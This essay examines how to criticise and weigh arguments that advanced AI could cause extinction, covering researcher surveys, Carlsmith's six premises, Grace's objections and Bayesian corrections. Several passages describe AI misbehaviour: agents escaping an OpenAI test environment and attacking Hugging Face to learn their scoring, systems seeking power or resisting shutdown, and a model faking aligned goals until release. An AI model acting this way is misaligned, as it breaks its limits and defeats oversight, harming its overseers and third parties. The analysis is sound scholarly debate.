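# Outside criticism of contested risk arguments: how to make it, receive it and judge it

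## What the dispute is about and who counts as an outsider

A contested risk argument is an argument that something could cause serious future harm, where informed people dispute the argument and no past case settles it. Earlier disputes of this kind concerned resource depletion, nuclear winter and climate change. The main case today is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Proponents think this argument is sound, or at least strong enough to justify action, while sceptics think it fails or that the risk is much smaller than proponents say.

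Much of the criticism comes from outside critics, meaning people who do not belong to the community that developed the argument, whatever their expertise. Some of the most interesting outside critics are professors of machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI.

### The argument about AI

Companies are building AI systems that may outperform people at almost every intellectual task, including building better AI. Developers shape these systems' aims through training, but nobody has a method that reliably instills the intended aims in a system much more capable than its makers. A system with slightly wrong aims would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, since both help with almost any aim. If it were capable enough, people could not stop or correct it, and the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

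This worry doesn't depend on malice. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Proponents also worry about people who would use AI to kill on purpose, for instance with an engineered virus, and press accounts often treat the two worries as one. A method for making AI systems obey would remove the worry about paper clips but not the worry about murderous users.

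Writers on the subject call the outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Studies draw the line in different places, and the figure of 10% has circulated in 2026 with at least three meanings. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% as his personal estimate that AI could kill all humans within a decade. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, 10% is the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no time limit. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts for a harm that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years, a threshold far below extinction.

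### Why no outcome settles it

There are no known cases of a species building machines more capable than itself, so nobody can count how often it goes badly. The timescale is also long. AI researchers who answered a 2016 survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. If the catastrophe came, it would be too late for anyone to learn from it.

Survival also teaches surprisingly little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk over the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. The decade passes and everyone is alive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that 10% was the right figure is now

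$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.47.$$

After ten uneventful years, this person's estimate has fallen from 50% to 47%. If governments took precautions in the meantime, even that small drop is hard to interpret, because proponents can attribute the uneventful years to them.

Then there are the stakes. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to 830 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 83 million. A sceptic who persuades everybody to divide their estimate by ten has won a large argument and may not have changed a single policy. (Whether anyone should multiply guesses like these by numbers like that is also in dispute.)

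Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticizes the argument for extinction risk because it can't be tested. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Her criticism seems right about the argument's conclusion, since nobody can run an experiment to show that the steps add up to extinction. It seems too strong about the steps themselves, because Anthropic and others already test whether a system deceives its overseers or breaks out of a restricted environment to finish a task.

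### Two ways to object

A rebutting objection gives reason to think a conclusion is false, while an undercutting objection removes the support for it without showing that it is false. Suppose a friend sees that a bakery's lights are on and concludes that it is open. "I was there a minute ago and the door was locked" is a rebutting objection. "Those lights are on a timer" is an undercutting one. The bakery may well be open, but the lights are no longer a reason to think so.

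Khlaaf's objection undercuts the argument for the risk. If she is right, proponents' confidence is unjustified, but it does not follow that the risk is small. A critic who also claims that the risk is small has to argue for that separately.

The same objection can rebut one claim but only undercut another. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a working virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because sequence, temperature and order all matter and one misplaced piece brings the whole thing down. This objection rebuts the claim that an AI could wipe people out with a virus of its own design. It can only undercut the broader claim that AI could cause extinction somehow, since it closes only one route.

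### Kinds of outsider

Xing is an outsider with expertise in a related field, who knows one step of the argument better than most proponents do. Another is Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who researches computer security at SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told Gulf News that the extinction arguments "just don't really hold water".

People disagree about how far such expertise extends. The blog Noahpinion urges its readers not to listen to biologists who doubt that AI could design a doomsday virus, because biologists know how hard the problem is for humans, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The argument has some merit, since AI systems now handle ordinary language, which human researchers never managed to reduce to rules. But the same reasoning would let a proponent dismiss any specialist who points to an obstacle, including those who are right. Noahpinion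 cites a couple of striking successes, but supporting the claim would require a count of how often specialists' doubts held up. The argument also applies more to designing a virus than to making and spreading one, where much of the difficulty Xing describes lies.

Generalist forecasters bring practice with probabilities rather than knowledge of AI. The best of them are superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, forecasters and the public for numerical predictions about AI and checks them as the dates arrive. This checking is an advantage over punditry, but the forecasters' record covers only questions whose answers become known, which excludes human extinction.

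A philosopher is trained to check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises and whether a word such as "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout. A good journalist asks who is speaking, on what evidence and with what interest. A layperson usually has no special knowledge of any step in the argument but lives with the result. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Such numbers matter for politics and for consent, but they are poor evidence about the size of the risk, since most respondents presumably learned of the argument from the same few weeks of news.

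### How the boundary moved

The AI risk argument began as outside criticism. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal traces the community behind it largely to the rationalist movement, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, and to effective altruism, which applies similar habits to charity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were theorising about superintelligence, AI that far outthinks people, long before anyone had a system that could hold a conversation. The insiders at that time were machine-learning researchers, most of whom were focused on other problems.

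*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself in a rapid loop. Only 12% thought the argument for it quite likely to be broadly correct, while half put its chances at 40% or lower. In the same survey, 47% wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority. That share was 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 72% of those who answered the latest survey, in December 2024, wanted more safety research. The rise shows the topic becoming respectable, but it doesn't measure belief in extinction, because the samples differ and the 2021 study defined safety broadly enough to include ordinary robustness.

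Institutional power shifted more than opinion did, and people who take the argument seriously now run laboratories that build AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on AI later won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

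So the critics are now the ones complaining of exclusion. An essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the industry sets the terms of the debate. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with critics either absent or confined to a sceptics' corner. Twenty years ago, a proponent of AI risk could have said much the same about machine learning.

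### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, with four rounds of questions to researchers who published at leading AI conferences and journals. The table combines AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which lists the size of each round, with the fullest press account of the newest round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

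| Asked in | Respondents | Even odds of machines better and cheaper at every task by | Median chance of extinction or a comparable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | at least 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Critics and proponents have quoted the 2023 round of the survey most. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put several versions of the extinction question to different random subsets of their respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the plainest version, which asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority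 gave very high numbers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines turned the median into a claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A median of 5% means only that about half the respondents gave 5% or more and about half gave 5% or less. Retellings can also err in the other direction. Noahpinion reports that more than half of the researchers see a significant chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

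AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. The general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions of it (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so the middle half of answers runs from 1% to 25%. This range suggests little consensus beyond the view that the question is open.

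The usual worry about these numbers is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond than those who don't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the newest round, which leaves plenty of room for this bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a decent reply for 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This addresses the concern that enthusiasts skewed the result, but it doesn't account for researchers who stayed away because they find the whole exercise silly. AI Impacts estimates that this group is perhaps a tenth of non-respondents, based on a tiny informal poll.

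A more serious problem is that the answers seem inconsistent. In the newest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view. This objection undercuts the forecasts without supporting a lower figure. AI Impacts concedes much of it and calls the answers rough estimates. It correctly says in the surveys' defence that they disprove what people used to claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

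Someone can also think a risk is substantial but rank other problems above it. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three worries for 2025 to 2030, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%.

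### Summer and autumn 2026

These researchers all answered before the events that made the dispute front-page news. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI computer-security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch, and points out that OpenAI restricted what METR could examine.

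Singal regards the incident as a small, clear instance of what proponents had long described, a system that breaks the limits placed on it in order to complete its task. That seems fair, but the agents did not take permanent control of anything, and sceptics most dispute the step from such a break-in to the end of humanity.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". One post in his thread had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. Hubinger backed him with the estimate of more than 10%, and later added that the risk from current models is low. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction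 warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

Critics responded just as quickly, and some suspected the companies of advertising their own importance. Prospect's essayist found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic over years-old claims. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that rules built around "a future fantasy" would distract from governing existing technology. Many people asked how software was supposed to kill everyone. Coxon admitted that he needed to work on his answer, writing that "unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

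## Setting out the argument and finding what a criticism changes

The people who asked in September how software could kill everyone were asking for the steps that would lead from a chatbot to a catastrophe. Until somebody writes those steps down, a critic can't point to the step that fails, and a proponent can defend whichever is easiest.

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper sets out the steps of its argument with unusual care. It is a good argument to practise on, partly because Carlsmith gave every step a probability and published his doubts about the result.

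### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do. He gives each probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

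| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
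| 5 | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is simply the product:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of premise 1, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so faster AI progress can't explain the whole revision. He must also have grown more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

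Extinction is not on the list. Premise 5 is about losing power, and Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. So Eric Xing's objection about viruses rules out only one way premise 5 could come true. Carlsmith mentions many others, including persuasion, hired human labour and the peaceful sale of useful goods and services.

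Premise 3 is also easy to misread. It compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that somebody would still want to use. A critic can therefore accept that safe systems are very hard to build and still reject the premise by arguing that companies won't release a system they can't trust. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He expects backlash, regulation and liability to deter companies, and ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release.

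A critic can do the same for an argument that nobody has written out. The critic starts with the conclusion, gives it a date and a threshold, and works backwards, asking what would have to happen just before it, until each step is something a person could investigate. For nuclear winter, the steps are roughly that a war sets cities on fire, the soot rises high enough to stay aloft for years, the surface cools, and harvests fail across much of the world. The critic then defines the terms, since a word such as "power" can easily change its meaning between steps. Showing the list to a proponent before attacking it also saves a lot of trouble.

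### Moving one premise

Suppose a critic persuades Carlsmith to halve his probability for premise 3, from 40% to 20%. The total probability also halves, from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect, because the total changes in the same proportion.

The premises differ in how far they can rise. Premise 6 already stands at 95%, so no argument for it can add more than about a quarter of a percentage point to the total. Premises 3 and 5 stand at 40%, and certainty that either is true would multiply the total by two and a half. A critic who attacks only premise 3 would have to lower it from 40% to less than 0.8% to bring the total below one in a thousand. That would take something close to a proof that the problem is easy, and few criticisms of premise 3 come near that.

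One criticism can also affect two premises. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger before a large one, and they are among his main reasons for doubting premise 4. They also matter for premise 5, because people who have seen a few accidents may be better at containing the next. If a historian of technology convinced him that governments usually react to accidents faster than he assumes, he might halve his probabilities for both premises, which would lower the overall probability to 1.3%.

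None of these shifts is large compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so his mood could change the total more than a criticism that halves it. The lasting value of a criticism is in showing which premise it changes and why.

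### Three objections

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) contains more than a dozen objections to practise on. Grace leads the project behind the surveys of AI researchers, so this is criticism from inside the community. Her objections address a three-step version of the argument: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be terrible for humans, and systems with terrible goals could take control of the future. Matching the objections to Carlsmith's premises therefore takes some judgement.

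One objection is that "goal-directed" can describe two kinds of AI. Companies want AI that pursues a goal so they don't have to work out every step themselves. The frightening kind consistently does whatever best serves its goal, even if that means seizing resources and removing people who are in the way. Grace doubts that demand for the first kind will produce the second. She imagines systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan, forecast and think about their strengths, but never consider seizing the world's resources, because that isn't part of the pattern they learned.

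Such systems would still count as planners by Carlsmith's definition, so premise 2 can survive this objection. The objection undercuts premises 3 and 4, which depend on planning leading to power-seeking. It doesn't show that they are false, since future systems might seek power anyway. Grace also offers a rebutting point, arguing that buyers would prefer milder systems because one that pursued its goal too single-mindedly would cause its owner trouble long before it threatened the world.

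Some proponents have tried to close the gap by proving mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to these theorems. If the challenges succeed, they undercut the support for premises 3 and 4 without showing that either is false.

Grace also objects more directly to premise 3. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single one could ruin the future. An AI that lacked the concept of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that people leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Systems that learn from many examples seldom make this mistake, and she shows eight computer-generated faces, all with noses. She suggests that if AI learns human values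 as well as it learns faces, it might act on them better than she does.

This is a rebutting objection, because it gives a reason to expect trained systems to end up close to what their makers intended. It works well against the idea that any small error is fatal, but less well against the worry that a system could learn exactly what people value and not care. Carlsmith's example is a chess program built to lose, which won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until people release it. Its real goals could be almost anything, however good the training examples were.

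The objection about corporations applies to the argument as a whole. Grace rewrites her three steps with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual person. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take over the world and ruin it. Most people think corporations cause real problems but don't expect them to end civilization, so an argument of this form must be missing something.

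This undercuts the argument without identifying the faulty step. It also shows that proponents need a relevant difference between AI systems and corporations. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that human abilities limit corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human organisation. That seems a decent answer, but a great deal then depends on how much more capable than people the systems would be, which falls under premise 5.

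Grace also argues that humans owe their power mostly to the knowledge and institutions they share, and only slightly to individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. So we shouldn't expect a single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo a whole society. This rebuts the version of premise 5 in which one slightly superhuman system takes over quickly. It is much weaker against many systems working together, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that we won't always face just one at a time. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

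She ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but says she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Both judgments fit her objections, in most of which she identifies quantities that nobody has measured.

### Long chains of reasoning

Sceptics often distrust arguments with many steps, and arithmetic partly supports them. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. People easily forget this when a story is told well, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. Carlsmith has some of the same unease about his own scenario, which seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong.

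Proponents' standard reply is that the critic has committed what Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his diagnosis that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability of a later stage has to assume that the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky suspected that the forecaster Nate Silver had neglected this when he estimated Donald Trump's chances of the Republican nomination stage by stage. If Trump won the early contests, he would be a stronger candidate than people had imagined beforehand.

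With invented numbers, suppose a candidate must clear four hurdles and each looks like a coin toss from the start. Multiplying gives 6%. But suppose that a candidate who clears the first hurdle has shown enough strength to have an 80% chance at each of the others. The right answer is then

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.26,$$

more than four times as high.

Carlsmith tries to avoid this error. He puts premise 4 at 65% because, he says, it becomes much more probable once he assumes premises 2 and 3. He concedes that people find it hard to imagine fully how they would see the world if the earlier premises were true. The correction can also go downwards. If safe AI has turned out to be very difficult, early failures might have frightened governments into action, which would make premise 4 less probable.

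People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any ten-premise argument, however good, at most an 11% chance of having all its premises true. Splitting the path to almost any risk into more steps can therefore lower the estimate of that risk. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He gives this result little weight because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

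A list of premises can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that this makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that the list starts from how a catastrophe could happen rather than from how people could reach a state in which one is very unlikely. If we start from the second question, survival may be the outcome that needs a long chain of successes. Somebody has to find a method that works, competitors have to adopt it, and it has to keep working as the systems improve.

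Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky, quantified his disagreement in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He used the three-premise version of the argument and arrived at 77%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
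| Deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | 17 |

Soares thinks that even 77% is probably a little low, because he may not have allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. But both men multiplied three numbers, so the multiplication can't explain most of the gap between them. The largest part comes from the last premise. Soares believes that an AI that could think well enough could design nanomachines able to kill everyone, and that it could hire people over the internet for the physical work. Carlsmith finds stories of takeover much harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking. This looks like a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. A chemist or a biologist might know more about it than either of them.

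The sceptics are right that a chain of claims can't be more probable than its least probable claim, even when the claims are unstated. An intuitive estimate of 30% still depends on AI becoming powerful, going wrong and winning, but the person giving it hasn't said how probable each of these is. The proponents are right that a small product proves little if some of the premises are optional or if the later probabilities weren't estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Neither complaint settles anything until somebody applies it to a particular step. A proponent who accuses a critic of the multiple-stage fallacy should be able to name the route the critic left out, or the premise that deserves a higher probability, and say what the total would then be.

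### When the argument itself may be wrong

Everything so far assumes that the list of premises is a sensible way to think about the problem, but it may not be. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), written years before Carlsmith's paper, shows how to allow for this. It deals with the opposite sort of argument, reassuring calculations such as those which found that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth.

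When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if the calculation is right. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning may be far greater than one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it isn't. P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

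Take an invented reassuring argument that puts the risk at 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The formula gives

$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011,$$

or about 11 in 1,000,000. That is eleven times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Now take an invented alarming argument that puts the risk at 30%. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 2% otherwise. Then

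$$0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.132,$$

so the risk is 13.2%, less than half of what the argument alone would suggest.

The correction raises the estimate if the risk without the argument is higher than the risk with it, and lowers the estimate if it is lower. Ord and colleagues concentrate on tiny estimates, which the correction can almost only raise, and mention that the reverse applies to extremely high ones. They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when the argument is very probably sound, as a good calculation in physics may be, but a reasonable person might give an argument about the future behaviour of machines that nobody has built only a 40% chance of being sound, and the correction then becomes very large.

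To gauge how often arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues look at retractions of biomedical papers. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This understates how many papers are wrong, since many wrong papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. These figures make it hard to believe anyone, on either side, who claims that a long argument about AI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

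It helps to ask what kind of error is likely. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. Carlsmith's calculation multiplies six numbers, so it is easy to check. The doubtful parts are the theory that capable planners tend to seek power and the model that represents the next half-century as six premises. Grace's point about goal-directedness casts doubt on the theory, while the complaint about missing routes concerns the model.

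The formula also shows how far an undercutting objection can lower the risk. In the alarming example, suppose a critic finds a flaw that cuts the chance that the argument is sound from 40% to 20%. The risk falls from 13.2% to 7.6%. If the critic cuts that chance to zero, the risk falls to 2%, the estimate for the case where the argument is unsound. Only a rebutting objection could take it lower.

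Much therefore depends on where that 2% came from, and two people can agree about every flaw in an argument but disagree about this number. If it were 10%, the original answer would have been 18% instead of 13.2%. A proponent might defend a high value by citing other arguments for the same conclusion, while a sceptic might defend a low one on the grounds that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, although nobody would be alive to say so if one had.

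Carlsmith says he tried, if only hazily, to include his general doubts in his probabilities. A critic who multiplies his 5% by a 40% chance that the argument is sound may therefore be counting those doubts twice.

### One number or two

An estimate of 13.2% combines a guess about AI, a guess about an argument, and a guess about what happens if the argument fails. The decimal place is absurd, and a single number may not be able to express this kind of uncertainty.

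In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says he wants experts to report two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so your belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. If somebody insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

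For a catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's state of mind as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. He converts them to a probability by leaving ignorance out:

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance would report a probability of 25%, and so would an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. The first is like someone who has inspected every side of a die and found stars on a quarter of them, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as those of sceptics and worried experts did in one study, could in principle hold the same belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they think they don't know.

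One problem with the proposal is that its formula for converting to a probability isn't the only reasonable one. Splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. Combining several experts is a bigger problem. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges this, and also that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody can measure.

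A danger also becomes more plausible in Lohn's sense the less anyone knows about it, and the second expert above would have to call catastrophe 99.7% plausible. Lohn thinks figures like this may motivate more aggressive policy. They could do the same for many other imaginable disasters about which people know just as little, so plausibility alone is a poor guide to how to allocate money.

For a decision that can't wait, a single probability may be enough. A government choosing today whether to pay for a precaution has to weigh its cost against the harm it might prevent, and belief and plausibility don't provide a way to do that. But the two experts at 25% should respond very differently to new evidence, since the first has little left to learn and a single good experiment might change the second's estimate a lot. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund the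 experiment.

It also matters to critics, because undercutting and rebutting objections change the three numbers differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a proponent starts at C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5. A good undercutting objection shows that half the evidence for catastrophe is worthless, which moves 0.1 from C to ignorance. A good rebutting objection supplies new evidence of safety, which moves 0.2 from ignorance to N.

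| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| After the undercutting objection | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| After the rebutting objection | 20% | 50% | 29% |

The first critic has weakened the case for catastrophe without making catastrophe any less plausible, while the second has left that case intact and added to the evidence for safety. These results would look much the same to someone who heard only the probabilities. Lohn suggests a way to tell them apart that takes little extra effort, which is to ask not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur, and then how strong the evidence is that it won't.

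## Recognising weak reasoning on both sides

A bad objection can win over an audience even though it neither undercuts nor rebuts anything. It can also leave the other side thinking that critics have nothing better to offer. Both sides of the AI dispute produce plenty of bad arguments, and most belong to a few familiar types.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

The best-known way to argue badly is to attack a straw man, a distorted version of what an opponent said. In 2006 the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that a speaker can get the same benefit without distorting anyone's words, by picking a weak opponent and so misrepresenting the whole debate (summarised in Ribeiro 2008, *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*). Philosophers now call this a weak man, a poor argument that somebody really made, treated as if it were the best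 available. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe a further type, the hollow man, a silly position that the speaker makes up and attributes to nobody in particular, often with the words "some say".

An essay in the magazine Persuasion appears to attack a straw man. According to the essay, the case for AI risk depends on systems improving themselves "without limit", whereas almost every real process eventually levels off. The second claim is true, but none of Carlsmith's six premises mentions self-improvement. A system that levelled off well above human ability would satisfy all of them. An answer to Carlsmith would have to show that the levelling off comes early enough to leave people in control.

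Jacob Coxon admitted in a thread on X that he found specific scenarios hard to convey. A critic who concludes from this that proponents have no scenarios is attacking a weak man, because the critic treats the thread as the best case for AI risk even though Carlsmith had written a much better one five years earlier.

To take an invented example, a proponent might create a hollow man by writing, "Some people apparently won't worry about AI until it has killed everyone." Probably no sceptic believes this, but because the proponent names nobody, no one can object to being misquoted.

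None of these moves is always wrong. Aikin and Casey give the example of someone who starts with the worst argument against gay marriage, one about a man marrying his box turtle, to get it out of the way. Somebody has to answer a bad argument if many people believe it. Aikin and Casey think the move becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to end the discussion early or to suggest that the opponents aren't worth hearing. So a critic can conclude that a popular argument fails, but not, from that alone, that the sceptics have no good arguments.

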